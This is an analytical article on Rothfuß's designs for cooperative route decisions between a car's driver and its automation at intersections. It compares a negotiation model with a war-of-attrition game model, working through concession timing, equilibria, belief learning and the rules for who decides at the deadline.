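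Straight on is the better road when both sets of scores count equally, so by this measure adaptation made the joint decision worse.

### Too little evidence from each junction

Negotiations at real junctions give the automation little data about the driver. If the driver and the automation agree immediately, the automation learns something about the driver's weights but nothing about the concession rate. Even in a longer dispute, the driver may never concede. Rothfuß therefore intends the automation to learn over several negotiations, and points out that Bayesian learning may need many observations to give consistent results.

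Silence mainly helps the vehicle distinguish quick drivers from slow ones. Telling a slow driver from a very slow one takes much longer. In the example conflict, a driver with a rate of 0.2 and one with a rate of 0.1 behave identically for the first 9.3 seconds, more than three quarters of the available time.

An automation that gives way early misses evidence about what the driver would have done next. At β = 0.7, the automation in the example gives way after 5.6 seconds because it estimates the driver's concession rate at 0.2. If the rate were really 0.5, the driver would have offered option 2 after 6.4 seconds, and waiting for this would have been worth 0.20 to the automation instead of 0.14. But the negotiation ends before then, and the driver's behaviour up to that point is consistent with both rates. The automation could therefore repeat this mistake at every junction without detecting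 it. The published rule does not make it hold out occasionally just to learn more.

The automation would learn more from a driver's words than from taps on a screen. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses a language model to track a negotiating partner's priorities through a written conversation. The model gives a probability for each of six possible rankings of those priorities and updates the probabilities at every turn in the conversation. There are also six ways to rank three roads, so something similar might work in a car that listened to its driver. However, people in a negotiation may say things for effect, which makes their words harder to interpret than a tap on an arrow.

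### A driver who doesn't fit the model

The automation assumes that the driver follows the same negotiation model and evaluates roads by the same kinds of scores, with different weights. It can't represent a driver who wants to turn left for a reason outside those scores, such as passing a friend's house. It also can't distinguish reluctance from inattention, because a driver who is watching a cyclist and hasn't looked at the touchscreen for 7 seconds produces the same evidence as one who is refusing to give in.

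The automation can misjudge even a driver who follows the model perfectly if the driver's true concession rate lies between two values on the grid. Take a driver with a rate of 0.7 and the same four hypotheses as before. After 3.4 seconds of silence, only the rates 0.2 and 0.5 are left. At 5.0 seconds the driver offers option 2, which fits neither. Of the hypotheses that regain some probability, only a rate of 1 fits, so the estimate jumps from 0.35 to 1. A driver with a rate of 1 would move on to option 3 at 6.9 seconds. When this driver doesn't, the estimate drops to 0.5. The standard deviation is zero after both jumps, so the automation treats a wrong estimate as certain and adapts to it at full speed.

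A finer grid would reduce this problem. So would a softer rule that made a hypothesis less likely, instead of excluding it, when an offer came slightly early or late. Rothfuß discusses such a rule, based on a normal distribution, but prefers the all-or-nothing version because it converges faster. Fast convergence matters with so few offers per junction, but people don't time their taps to a tenth of a second, and the all-or-nothing rule can exclude a hypothesis because of a small deviation.

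### A driver who adapts too

The driver may also be learning about the automation, but Rothfuß assumes that drivers don't change their behaviour through long-term learning. The adaptation rule also doesn't predict how the driver will respond when the automation changes its concession rate. If both sides adapt quickly, each is trying to estimate behaviour that keeps changing. Rothfuß's solution is to make the automation adapt slowly enough that its behaviour seems almost constant to the driver.

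Slow adaptation still leaves drivers an incentive to be stubborn. At β = 0.7, a driver in the example conflict who concedes steadily (ε = 1) gets option 2, worth 5 points, after 3.4 seconds, while one who concedes late (ε = 0.2) gets option 1, worth 7 points, after 5.6 seconds. Someone who drives the car every day could discover that waiting about two seconds longer brings a better result. At β = 0.95 the automation holds out, and a driver with ε = 0.2 gets only 1 point.

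Programs that negotiate with each other can protect themselves by refusing to concede to stubborn opponents. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a program for negotiation tournaments that makes large concessions near the deadline to opponents who concede late, but none to those who hardly concede at all. The reasoning is that these hardliners do well only by exploiting others, so failing to agree hurts them more in the tournament. A car can't use this defence because it has to take one of the roads.

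### Adapting between junctions

The automation must adapt more slowly than it learns, because otherwise it would react to estimates that haven't settled. Rothfuß suggests that when the automation expects very few offers at a junction, it could update its estimates and its concession rate just once, after the negotiation. During each negotiation it would follow a fixed curve based on what it had learned at earlier junctions. This is more cautious than the published simulation, where the automation changed its behaviour partway through a single negotiation.

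Updating its estimate of the driver only after each junction makes the automation's behaviour steadier and gives the driver a chance to get used to it, but the automation then can't respond to anything unusual at the current junction. If a normally easygoing driver refuses to give way because the road ahead is flooded, the automation attributes the refusal to the driver's character and adjusts its behaviour at the next junction, where the refusal may no longer be relevant. With a new driver, the automation has no earlier junctions to draw on, so Rothfuß proposes starting with the average human concession rate of about 0.2. At the first disputed junction, the driver therefore faces an automation set up for an average person.

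## How does the war-of-attrition model decide when to give way?

In the war-of-attrition model, the driver and the automation both hold out while the losses from disagreeing build up, rather than lowering their demands on a schedule. Each gives way once it would lose more by waiting any longer than it can expect to gain. The timing depends on how much each side has at stake and how much it believes the other has at stake.

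### From animal contests to intersections

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to explain contests in which two animals face each other over a prize, such as food or territory, until one leaves. Both lose time and energy while the contest lasts. In this first version, the prize was worth the same to both animals, and both knew its value. Under these assumptions, no fixed quitting time is stable, because a rival who expected it would stay a moment longer. The stable solution is to quit at random. If the prize is worth v and each animal loses one unit of value per second of waiting, each must quit at a rate of 1/v per second, so that its rival's expected gain from waiting another second equals the rival's loss. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call this result unsatisfactory because, on average, an animal gains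 nothing by competing.

The assumption that each player's valuation is private came after the 1974 model, although Rothfuß describes that model as including it. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, credits the assumption to work from 1978 onwards by Bishop, Cannings, Maynard Smith and Riley. With private valuations, animals no longer need to quit at random. A hungrier animal waits longer, and its rival can't predict when it will leave because the rival can't see how hungry it is.

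Economists have since used the model for many disputes in which each side hopes the other will give way. Myatt lists strikes, firms that lose money in a shrinking industry while waiting for a competitor to close, and companies promoting rival technical standards.

The Karlsruhe group looked at other games before choosing the war of attrition. In Rubinstein's bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize that loses value over time. A choice between roads can't be divided, and drivers don't wait for their turn. Differential games, which engineers use to model shared steering, describe two players acting continuously on the same moving system, but their solution methods assume that both want to follow similar paths. Some existing games have a deadline and separate options, but they assume that each side knows the other's preferences, in which case the players agree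 immediately.

In the war of attrition, each side's stakes are private and the pressure to agree grows with time. The usual form allows only two options and a penalty that rises at a constant rate, so Rothfuß and colleagues generalised both. *Cooperative Decision Making in Cooperative Control Systems by means of Game Theory* (Rothfuß, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2019) presents their approach, and *The n-Stage War of Attrition and its Inverse Game* (Rothfuß, Tanaka and colleagues, 2020) extends it to several options.

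### The rule for two options

Suppose only two roads are available, and the driver and the automation want different ones. Whoever gives way gets its second choice, so each player's stake, δ, is the difference between its utilities for the two roads. Both players build up the same disagreement cost, c(t), which starts at zero and always rises. A player's payoff is its utility for the agreed road minus the cost when they agree.

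At any time t, a player can give way or wait a moment longer. Waiting adds cost at the rate c′(t), the slope of the cost curve. It may also win the player δ, if the other side gives way in that moment. If r(t) is the rate at which an opponent who has held out until t gives way, waiting is worthwhile as long as δ·r(t) is greater than c′(t). The threshold τ is the time at which the two are equal:

δ · r(τ) = c′(τ)

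The cost built up so far doesn't appear in this condition, because a player can't recover it by giving way.

The rate r depends on the other side's stake, which the player doesn't know. The player has only a belief about it, where F(x) is the probability that the stake is at most x and f(x) is the corresponding density. Rothfuß, following a textbook by Fudenberg and Tirole, assumes that both sides use the same threshold rule and that a higher stake means a longer wait. An opponent with a small stake would give way early, so as the wait continues the player can rule out the smallest stakes first and then larger ones.

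Suppose a player has ruled out every stake below x. The probability that the other side's stake lies in the next small step, from x to x + dx, is then f(x)/(1 − F(x)) · dx. While the contest passes through this step, the cost rises by a small amount dc. Since both sides use the same rule, a player whose own stake is x reaches its threshold at the same moment, so for that player the expected gain must equal the extra cost:

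x · f(x)/(1 − F(x)) · dx = dc

Adding up these steps from zero to the player's own stake gives the cost at which it gives way:

c(τ) = ∫ x · f(x)/(1 − F(x)) dx, taken from 0 to δ

The threshold is the time at which the cost curve reaches this value.

As an example, suppose both sides' beliefs follow a Rayleigh distribution with σ = 2, a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero, peaks at a stake of 2 points and then tails off. For this distribution, f(x)/(1 − F(x)) is x/σ², or x/4, and the integral is δ³/12. With the cost curve c(t) = 0.05t², where t is in seconds, the threshold is τ = √(δ³/0.6).

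| Player's stake | Cost at threshold | Threshold | Chance that the other side yields first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.3 s | 12% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.7 s | 39% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 6.7 s | 68% |
| 4 | 5.33 | 10.3 s | 86% |
| 6 | 18.00 | 19.0 s | 99% |

A player with a stake of 4 holds out until it has lost 5.33 points in the dispute, more than it could win. This can be rational because the player has already lost most of those points by the time it considers the last second of waiting. Under these beliefs, an opponent with a larger stake is also more likely to be near its limit at each further step, so waiting another step can still be worthwhile.

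In the war-of-attrition model, unlike the negotiation model, the timing depends on how much the choice matters to a player. Cutting a player's stake from 2 to 0.2 brings the threshold forward from 3.7 seconds to about 0.1 seconds. When both sides hold the same beliefs, the one with more at stake always waits longer, as the argument for equal authority requires. But this works only if a point means as much in the software's calculation as it does to the driver, and nothing guarantees that.

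### Several options, one stage at a time

With more than two options, giving way may not end the dispute, because the next road on one player's list may be one the other hasn't offered. Players then have to consider which option the other will offer next as well as when. People don't think far enough ahead to consider every possible continuation. Rothfuß reports that accounting for all of them left no formula for the thresholds, only numerical methods that became almost unmanageable beyond three options.

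The model therefore divides the dispute into stages. A stage ends when one side makes a new offer, and with four options there are at most three stages. The central assumption is that each player treats the current stage as the last. The player compares its current offer with the next option on its list, takes the difference as its stake and calculates a threshold.

The player that gives way has lost the stage, and the other has won it. The winner keeps its threshold, since it is still defending the same offer. It could work out from the loser's timing how much the loser had at stake, but the model treats a player's successive stakes as independent, so this wouldn't help it predict the next one. (In practice they are not quite independent. If utilities run from 1 to 7 and a player's first gap is 4 points, the remaining gaps can't add up to more than 2.)

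The loser moves on to its next option and needs a new threshold. It has also learned that the winner's stake is larger than its own was. It therefore removes the smaller stakes from its belief and rescales the rest. If S is the total of the stakes it has given up since it last won a stage (or since the start), c₁ is the cost so far and δ is its new stake, it gives way again when the cost reaches

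c(τ) = c₁ + ∫ x · f(S + x)/(1 − F(S + x)) dx, taken from 0 to δ

Here τ counts from the start of the dispute. The process repeats until the two agree.

### The example conflict as a war of attrition

In the example conflict, the driver's points are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the automation's are 1, 2, 3 and 7. The driver's stake is 2 points in every stage, and the automation's first stake is 4 points. With the same Rayleigh beliefs and cost curve as before, the automation's threshold is 10.3 seconds, and it keeps this threshold as long as it wins.

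| Stage | Extra cost the driver accepts | Total cost | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Offers option 2 at 3.7 s |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.33 | Offers option 3 at 6.8 s |
| 3 | 2.67 | 5.00 | Offers option 4 at 10.0 s, and they agree |

The driver makes all three concessions, the last of them a third of a second before the automation would have made its first. The automation gets its first choice and a payoff of 7 − 5 = 2 points. The driver gets 1 − 5 = −4. If the driver had offered option 4 immediately, they would have agreed on the same road and the driver would have kept 1 point. (In the negotiation model, with the concession rates used earlier, the same conflict ended with option 2.)

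Together the two end up with −2 points, because they used up 10 points reaching a decision worth 8. Even immediate agreement on option 3, which has the lowest total, would have left them with 6.

A different belief can reverse the result, even when what each side wants stays the same. Suppose both sides think that every stake from 0 to 6 points is equally likely. The driver then offers option 2 after 2.9 seconds and option 3 after 4.9 seconds. At 7.2 seconds the automation reaches its threshold and also offers option 3, so they settle on the even split with about 0.4 points each.

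### What the driver pays for looking one stage ahead

Part of the driver's loss is bad luck, because the driver can't know that this automation has 4 points at stake. At the start, the driver believes there is a 39 per cent chance that the automation will give way within 3.7 seconds. If its giving way really ended the dispute, holding out for this long would be worth about 0.29 points more on average than giving way at once.

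But winning the first stage would not end the dispute. If the automation gave way, it would offer option 3, while the driver still wanted option 1. Losing the stage would not secure option 2 either, because the automation hasn't offered it. The driver calculates as if the choice were between 7 points and 5, even though the dispute can end at 3 or 1. At each new stage, the driver has another 2 points to defend, and never compares the total cost of 5 points with the 6-point difference between the best and worst roads.

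The loser's formula also contains a mistake that makes the later waits too long. The formula implies that a driver with a new stake of x and an automation with a stake of S + x would give way at the same moment. In the second stage, an automation with a stake of 4 would therefore give way at 6.8 seconds, but under the model's own rule for winners it holds out until 10.3 seconds.

The driver therefore expects too much from waiting. After the first stage, the driver knows that the automation's stake is above 2. Only an automation with a stake below about 3.04 would give way by 6.8 seconds, so the driver's chance of winning the second stage is 48 per cent. The formula gives 78 per cent because it assumes that an automation with any stake between 2 and 4 would give way by then. By waiting until 6.8 seconds, the driver would on average gain 0.96 points and lose 1.20. When the automation has still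 not given way by then, the driver concludes that its stake must be more than 4, although it is exactly 4.

At 3.7 seconds, every automation still in the contest has more than 2 points at stake, while the driver can gain only 2 from each further wait. Even a driver who looks only one stage ahead does best to make the remaining concessions at once. The driver would then agree to option 4 at 3.7 seconds and receive 0.33 points instead of −4, and the automation would receive 6.33 instead of 2.

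### Is there only one equilibrium?

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. When stakes are private, this means better on average, given the player's beliefs. In games that unfold over time, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires that players update their beliefs consistently with what they observe and that their strategies remain optimal at every later point.

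Rothfuß claims that the strategy for several options is the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The proof shows that each threshold is optimal for its stage, then extends this result to the whole dispute by assuming that every stage is the last. The extension holds only for players who wrongly believe that assumption. In the example conflict, the driver's second threshold isn't optimal even for its own stage. The claim therefore fails for the version with several options, although the staged procedure could still be a useful description of how people behave.

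The rule for two options is better supported. If both sides hold the same beliefs and use the same formula, neither can gain by departing from it, but other pairs of strategies might be just as stable. Rothfuß argues that the equilibrium is unique because the formula gives exactly one threshold for each stake. This shows that one strategy is well defined, but the derivation assumes that both sides use the same rule, so it excludes every equilibrium in which they don't. The thesis also cites work by Bulow and Klemperer, which Myatt gives as an example of research that focuses on symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy.

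Riley had already found other equilibria in 1980, for stakes that follow an exponential distribution. In each, one side waits longer than under the symmetric rule and the other gives way sooner, and the ratio between them can take any positive value. Nalebuff and Riley then proved that a continuum of equilibria exists for a broad class of distributions. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, Amann and Leininger (1996) contrast the war of attrition, which has infinitely many equilibria, with related auctions where all bidders pay what they bid, which have only one.

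According to Myatt, the extra equilibria arise because the winner of a war of attrition waits only until the loser quits. Planning to hold out for an hour therefore adds no delay if the other side gives way after a second. A player who expects such stubbornness does best to give way early, which makes the stubborn plan a good one.

*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) gives a general solution that also covers Rayleigh beliefs. In the two-option example, the solution gives one equilibrium for every possible cut-off below which drivers give way immediately. The table shows what happens when the driver and the automation both have a stake of 2.

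| Drivers give way at once if their stake is below | Driver's threshold | Automation's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the symmetric rule) | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| 1 | 2.0 s | 4.8 s |
| 2 | 0 s | 5.8 s |

The mirror-image equilibria, in which the automation gives way early, are equally stable. The driver and the automation reach one equilibrium or another depending on what each expects of the other.

Nalebuff and Riley show that any visible difference between two groups, such as age or colour among animals, can sustain such expectations, even if it has nothing to do with the prize. The difference between a person and a car's software is obvious. If drivers come to believe that the car never backs down, they will give way early, and a car designed to respond optimally will then hold out. A car with a reputation for giving way would produce the opposite pattern.

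Extra conditions can remove this ambiguity. Fudenberg and Tirole, writing about firms leaving an industry, found a single equilibrium if either firm might be able to stay in profitably forever. Nalebuff and Riley get the same result by supposing that each animal has some chance of becoming enraged and never giving in. If beliefs about the two sides are the same, the surviving equilibrium is the symmetric one. Myatt shows that a time limit also works if the players decide the outcome by lot when time runs out and some of them would always fight that long. (The abstract of Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero's paper says that two of the standard remedies work only when stakes have an upper limit, but a note in its appendix withdraws this.)

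Some of these conditions are plausible in a car. A driver who isn't looking at the touchscreen never gives in, and the intersection sets a time limit, although the outcome after that is not a lottery. But Rothfuß didn't build such conditions into the model, and they support the symmetric rule only if beliefs about the driver and the automation are identical. Nalebuff and Riley note that no equilibrium with equal thresholds exists when the two distributions differ. The Karlsruhe formula allows different distributions for human and machine, and when they differ, its thresholds are generally not an equilibrium.

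Unequal beliefs about the two sides' strength can also determine who gives way. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that with a deadline there is one equilibrium, in which the side seen as weaker gives way quickly, even if the perceived difference is small. The longer the deadline, the closer this comes to giving way instantly. Because the outcome depends on the general belief about a player's stakes, a driver with an unusually good reason to turn left would give way as fast as any other, and the joint decision would no longer reflect what that driver knows.

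*War-of-Attrition with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* comes closest to covering a dispute over four roads with unknown preferences, though none of these results covers one directly. In it, Pęski studies two players who bargain over a mixed bundle of goods without knowing what the other values. The game can have several equilibria when each player is one of two types, but it has essentially one when there is a continuous range of types and demands take a restricted form.

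### Learning what the driver has at stake

The threshold formula requires a belief about the driver's stakes. The game assumes that this belief is common knowledge, but a real car has to estimate it. Rothfuß suggests two starting points. The automation can assume either that every stake within the range of its own stakes is equally likely, or that the driver's stakes follow the same distribution as its own. The driving simulator used the first assumption. Rothfuß built the automation's own distribution from the gaps between its utilities at all the junctions in the simulated city.

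If the automation starts by treating all driver stakes in the range as equally likely, and its own stake is the largest in the range, the integral in the threshold formula grows without limit and the automation never gives way in that stage. This is consistent with its belief that no driver could have more at stake, which implies that any driver should give way first. But the range came from the automation's utilities and contains no information about the driver.

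The automation then corrects its belief by running the formula backwards, which Rothfuß and colleagues call the inverse game. If the driver gives way, the automation takes the cost at that moment as the driver's threshold and calculates the stake that would produce it. In the first stage of the example conflict, the driver gives way at 3.65 seconds, when the cost is 0.67. Setting δ³/12 equal to 0.67 gives a stake of 2, which is correct. The method tolerates small timing errors. If the driver tapped the screen half a second later, the estimate would be 2.18.

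If the automation gives way first, it learns only that the driver's stake is higher than a certain value. It then rules out stakes below that value and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

In both cases, the automation mixes the new information with its old belief. After stage m,

new belief = m/(m + 1) · old belief + 1/(m + 1) · new information

When the driver has given way, the new information is a distribution with all its probability on the estimated stake. The starting assumption has half of the weight after one observation and a quarter after three. Every stage counts equally, however long ago it was, because Rothfuß assumes that the distribution of a driver's stakes doesn't change.

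The calculation also assumes that the driver is following the equilibrium strategy, so, as in the negotiation model, the automation can mistake distraction for reluctance. Rothfuß acknowledges that the reasoning is circular even when drivers are attentive. The automation interprets the driver's behaviour assuming that both sides' strategies are settled, but each new estimate changes its own strategy, and the driver would have to know about that change for the belief to remain common knowledge.

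If the automation updates its belief during a dispute, the new threshold can be negative, meaning that under the new belief it should already have given way. Rothfuß proposes either treating such a threshold as zero or updating only after the dispute ends.

Myatt finds that uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. If the car learns the driver's stakes precisely but the driver learns little about the car's, the car could therefore gain an advantage unrelated to which road is better.

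### Choosing the cost curve

The designer also has to choose c(t), which must start at zero, rise smoothly and be the same for both sides. Rothfuß recommends a curve proportional to t², which is close to the average shape estimated from people's concessions. As a rule of thumb, the cost at the deadline should be of the same order as the difference between the automation's best and worst utilities. In the example conflict, this difference is 6 points and the deadline is 12 seconds, so an exact match would be c(t) = 0.042t². The curve used above, 0.05t², reaches 7.2 points at the deadline.

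The threshold formula determines the cost at which each side gives way, and the curve only converts that cost into a time. Changing the curve therefore can't alter the order in which the sides give way, the road they agree on or the points they lose, as long as both face the same curve and the change doesn't push a concession past the deadline. The table compares three curves for the example conflict, all of which reach 7.2 points after 12 seconds.

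| Cost proportional to | Driver's first concession | Agreement on option 4 | Automation's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1.1 s | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| t² | 3.7 s | 10.0 s | 10.3 s |
| t⁴ | 6.6 s | 11.0 s | 11.1 s |

The driver ends up with −4 points under every curve. To avoid this loss, a designer would have to change the beliefs or the staged procedure. The driver really suffers the loss if holding out is as unpleasant as the curve assumes, but if the curve is only a device for making the software give way, the loss exists only in the calculation.

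The rule of thumb doesn't ensure that the automation gives way in time. With the example's beliefs and cost curve, a player with a stake of more than about 4.4 points would still be holding out when the car reached the intersection. Rothfuß therefore mentions adding a steep rise to the curve just before the deadline. The remaining concessions would then come in the last moments, when a driver would have little time to respond.

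In the driving simulator, the designers set the height of the curve separately for each junction. Travel-time scores there always run from 0 to 1, so an automation that considers only travel time has the same stake whether two roads differ by twenty seconds or ten minutes. It holds out equally long in both cases, so the driver can't tell from its persistence whether the detour matters.

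## What does each model assume about its partner, and who prevails when time runs out?

In the example conflict, the car takes the driver's second choice under the negotiation model, but under the war-of-attrition model it takes the automation's first choice, which is the driver's last.

| | Negotiation model | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| First concession | Automation, at 6.9 s | Driver, at 3.7 s |
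| Agreement | Option 2, at 9.3 s | Option 4, at 10.0 s |
| Concessions by the driver | 1 | 3 |
| Concessions by the automation | 2 | 0 |
| Points for the driver | 5 | 1 |
| Points for the automation | 2 | 7 |

(The points leave out the disagreement cost, which takes another 5 from each side in the war of attrition.)

Much of this gap comes from the settings. The negotiation example paired a driver who concedes late (ε = 0.2) with an automation that concedes steadily (ε = 1), while the war of attrition gave both sides the same beliefs and the same cost curve. An automation with ε = 0.05 would have got option 4 in the negotiation too. If both sides in the war of attrition had thought every stake from 0 to 6 points equally likely, they would have settled on option 3.

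The type of model affects the outcome even when both partners are treated alike. With equal concession rates, the negotiation ends with option 3, the even split, while the war of attrition, with the beliefs used in the table, still ends with option 4. The negotiation model compares every option with a partner's favourite. Option 3 is 4 points below the favourite for both the driver and the automation, so both offer it at the same moment. The war of attrition considers one step at a time. The automation reaches option 3 in a single step of 4 points, which it resists for a long time, while the driver reaches it in two steps of 2 points and concedes each fairly easily. A driver whose preferences decline gradually is therefore at a disadvantage in the war of attrition, even when the total loss is the same.

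### The assumptions side by side

The next table follows a comparison by Rothfuß, with a row added for depth of reasoning.

| | Negotiation model | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to agree | A fixed deadline | A cost that rises with time |
| Knowledge of the partner | An estimate based on the partner's offers | A probability distribution over the partner's stakes |
| Depth of reasoning | Level 1, or level 2 with adaptation | Level 2, but only one stage ahead |
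| What an offer conveys | An option, possibly with extra information | An option only |
| When behaviour adapts | During a dispute or between disputes | After each new offer |
| Agreement by the deadline | Guaranteed under certain conditions | Not guaranteed |

The negotiation formula includes the deadline, so doubling the available time makes every concession come twice as late. The war-of-attrition formula has no deadline, so a driver and an automation given 24 seconds instead of 12 would concede at the same moments unless the designer changed the cost curve. Rothfuß therefore considers the negotiation model better when time is short and the war of attrition unsuitable for highly time-sensitive decisions. An intersection has a natural deadline, but other shared tasks may not. Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann faced this problem in *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*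 with a robot that accompanies hospital patients to examination rooms.

The models differ less in the second row than they appear to, because both use probabilities. The negotiating automation averages its guesses about the driver and plans as if the average were correct. The war-of-attrition automation uses its whole distribution to calculate a threshold, so it accounts for its uncertainty. But that distribution covers only the size of the driver's next step, not which road the driver would offer next. The negotiation model's estimate includes the driver's weights, so it also predicts the order of the roads.

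Rothfuß classifies negotiators by depth of reasoning. A negotiator that only follows its own curve is level 1, since it ignores the other side's strategy. It reaches level 2 if it estimates the other side's behaviour and plans a response. The war of attrition also counts as level 2, because each player weighs what the other might have at stake.

An offer in the negotiation model can also show how important an option is. In the study that supplied the example conflict, a participant could mark an option as more important with a double or triple click, giving up one or two points to do so. The automation could do the same at times determined by the model. With ε = 1 in the example conflict, it would raise the importance of option 4 when its target falls below 6 points at 1.7 seconds and again when the target falls below 5 points at 3.4 seconds. It makes its first concession at 6.9 seconds.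 The strongest mark therefore comes when the automation is closest to giving way, though most drivers would probably take it as a sign that the automation is far from doing so.

The war of attrition has no such marks, because players can communicate only through their moves. A player can show that it has a lot at stake only by continuing to wait. This means that a player loses time by bluffing, but it also makes every explanation slow.

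A negotiating automation that updates only between junctions keeps to its schedule during a dispute whatever the driver does, while in the war of attrition only the side that has just conceded recalculates its threshold. A driver's concession does not make the automation concede sooner in either case. People who give ground usually expect something in return, so a driver who gets nothing may well stop conceding. Only a negotiating automation that adapts during a dispute could respond to a driver's concession by giving way earlier, and the published adaptation rule allows this only if it benefits the automation.

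### Where a real driver is least likely to fit

The negotiation model's least plausible assumption is that the driver concedes along a fixed curve. Once the driver's utilities and concession rate are set, the driver's offers depend only on elapsed time. In the example conflict, the driver first concedes at 9.3 seconds, whether the automation has made two concessions or none. A real driver who had seen the car concede at 6.9 and 8.6 seconds might wait for a third concession. Rothfuß cites research in which people facing complex decisions showed signs of reflecting and adapting, which is hard to reconcile with a curve that doesn't depend on the partner's behavior. Adaptation partly fixes this on the automation's side, but the automation still interprets the driver's offers as points on a fixed curve.

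The war of attrition assumes, less plausibly, that the driver and the automation both know the cost curve and the two distributions of stakes, and that both play the equilibrium strategy that follows from them. No driver has this information. In the simulator, the driver saw a shrinking bar that showed the remaining time.

Even a driver with all this information might not play the equilibrium, because doing so takes more reasoning than people usually do. In the version with two options and the same cost curve, a driver who reasons at level 1 expects the car to give way at a random moment within the 12 seconds. With 2 points at stake, this driver does best to give way after 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.7 in equilibrium. With 4 points at stake, the driver does best to hold out for the full 12 seconds, compared with 10.3 in equilibrium. Since level-1 drivers can give way either earlier or later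 than the equilibrium predicts, the automation can't correct for their reasoning simply by assuming that drivers are more patient than the formula predicts.

Either model can be useful even if its assumption is false, because people might concede at roughly the predicted moments for other reasons. A negotiating automation that misjudges the driver may get a worse road or waste a few seconds, but it still agrees before the deadline as long as it values every road above zero. If the war-of-attrition automation overestimates what a threshold is worth, however, it and the driver may not agree at all.

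### The patient driver

Rothfuß acknowledges that people could exploit the negotiation design's reliability. In the example conflict, a driver who holds out for one more second, from 9.3 to 10.3 seconds, gets option 1 instead of option 2, a gain of 2 points.

Rothfuß hopes that the automation could counter such stubbornness by adapting, either becoming equally stubborn or conceding early to avoid a pointless dispute. Becoming stubborn works against drivers who eventually give way, but it only lengthens the wait with a driver who never does. At ε = 0.1, the lowest rate allowed in the simulator, the automation would offer option 1 after 11.8 seconds instead of 10.3, and the driver would still get all 7 points. If the automation conceded early, the driver would get the same road sooner.

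How much this matters depends on why the driver is holding out. A driver who outlasts the automation and turns into a traffic jam has to sit in it, so drivers who understand this have some reason not to exploit the design. But a driver who is confidently wrong has no reason to stop holding out, and this is the driver who most needs to hear the automation's objection.

### The stubborn automation

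Rothfuß expects the war-of-attrition design to yield less than the negotiation design and possibly be stubborn. In the example conflict, though, a driver who never concedes still wins, only 1.2 seconds later than in the negotiation. The automation offers option 3 at 10.3 seconds, option 2 at 10.9 and option 1 at 11.5.

A small change in the automation's utilities reverses this. Suppose options 1 to 4 are worth 1, 1.5, 2 and 7 points to the automation instead of 1, 2, 3 and 7. Its first step down is then 5 points instead of 4, which raises its threshold from 10.3 to 14.4 seconds. The car reaches the intersection at 12 seconds, so the two are still deadlocked when it arrives. With the same change, the patient driver in the negotiation model still gets option 1 at 10.3 seconds.

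A steep rise in the cost curve just before the deadline would prevent the deadlock, but the automation would then give way to every driver willing to wait, as the negotiating automation does. Without the steep rise, the vehicle needs a separate rule for when time runs out.

### Who decides at the deadline

If the driver and the automation failed to agree in the driving simulator, the car followed the driver's choice in the negotiation design and the automation's choice in the war-of-attrition design. The negotiation design needed such a rule despite its guarantee of agreement because its automation valued the worst road at zero.

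Whichever side these rules favour can refuse any other outcome and wait. A conflict deal, which Rothfuß left out of the negotiation model, creates the same problem.

A rule of this kind also changes the war of attrition. The game treats a failure to agree as infinitely bad for both players, and its thresholds ignore any rule that would give one of them its preferred road. In the original example conflict, the formula has the automation give way at 10.3 seconds, when it has built up a cost of 5.33 points. Waiting until the deadline would cost it another 1.87 points. If the rule then awarded it option 4, which is worth 4 points more to it than option 3, it would do better to wait. From 8.0 seconds onward, the remaining cost is at most 4 points, so an automation that took the rule into account would never give way after that.

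A driver who knew the rule would see that holding out past 8 seconds only prolongs the dispute, which still ends with the automation's choice. The sensible course would be to push for a compromise early or give way at once. Participants in the simulator didn't know which design they were dealing with, so they couldn't have reasoned this way at the first few junctions. Owners who drove the car every day could learn the rule and might then behave differently from the participants.

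### Is either design equal authority?

Rothfuß arranges the designs on a line from driver leadership to automation leadership, with equal authority in the middle. The negotiation design falls on the driver's side and the war-of-attrition design on the automation's because of how each dispute ends if nobody gives in. Negotiation theory is meant to produce agreement, so its agents must eventually concede, while the players in game theory are independent and may never concede.

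For the negotiation design, this position follows from the model, provided that the automation values every road above zero. For the war-of-attrition design, it depends on a separate choice by the designer, because the game does not require the automation to prevail at the deadline. Rothfuß's design guidelines leave that choice open. If the designer let the driver prevail instead, a driver willing to wait would always get the road they wanted, and the design would count as one that favors the driver.

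Both designs meet the definition of equal authority until the deadline, because neither partner can overrule the other before then. Rothfuß concedes that the equality ends at the deadline if they haven't agreed, and adds that two people or two computer programs would have the same problem. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the car's designer decides before the journey which partner will prevail. Two friends who can't agree on a restaurant don't know in advance who would win, and may both go hungry.

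Because a driver may never concede, a system can guarantee agreement only by giving the driver the last word. Without that guarantee, its designers must still decide who gets the last word. Designers of shared steering can avoid this choice by setting the weight λ described by Wang and colleagues to one half, but a choice between roads has no midpoint. Tossing a coin at the deadline would treat both sides equally, but it would ignore everything they know about the roads, and few people would want a car that turned at random. Alternating the last word between driver and automation from one junction to the next would be more predictable, and equal on average, though not in any single dispute.

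### Serious decisions and the law

According to Rothfuß, only the human may make the final decision when the consequences are serious, for regulatory and ethical reasons, but it can be reasonable to let the automation prevail when only comfort is at stake. This would limit the war-of-attrition design, with the deadline rule from the simulator, to choices such as avoiding a traffic jam.

The boundary is difficult to draw at a real intersection. The same left turn may mean four more minutes in traffic one day and a flooded street the next. The software would have to recognise which kind of decision it faced before applying the right rule, and it might misclassify the decision.

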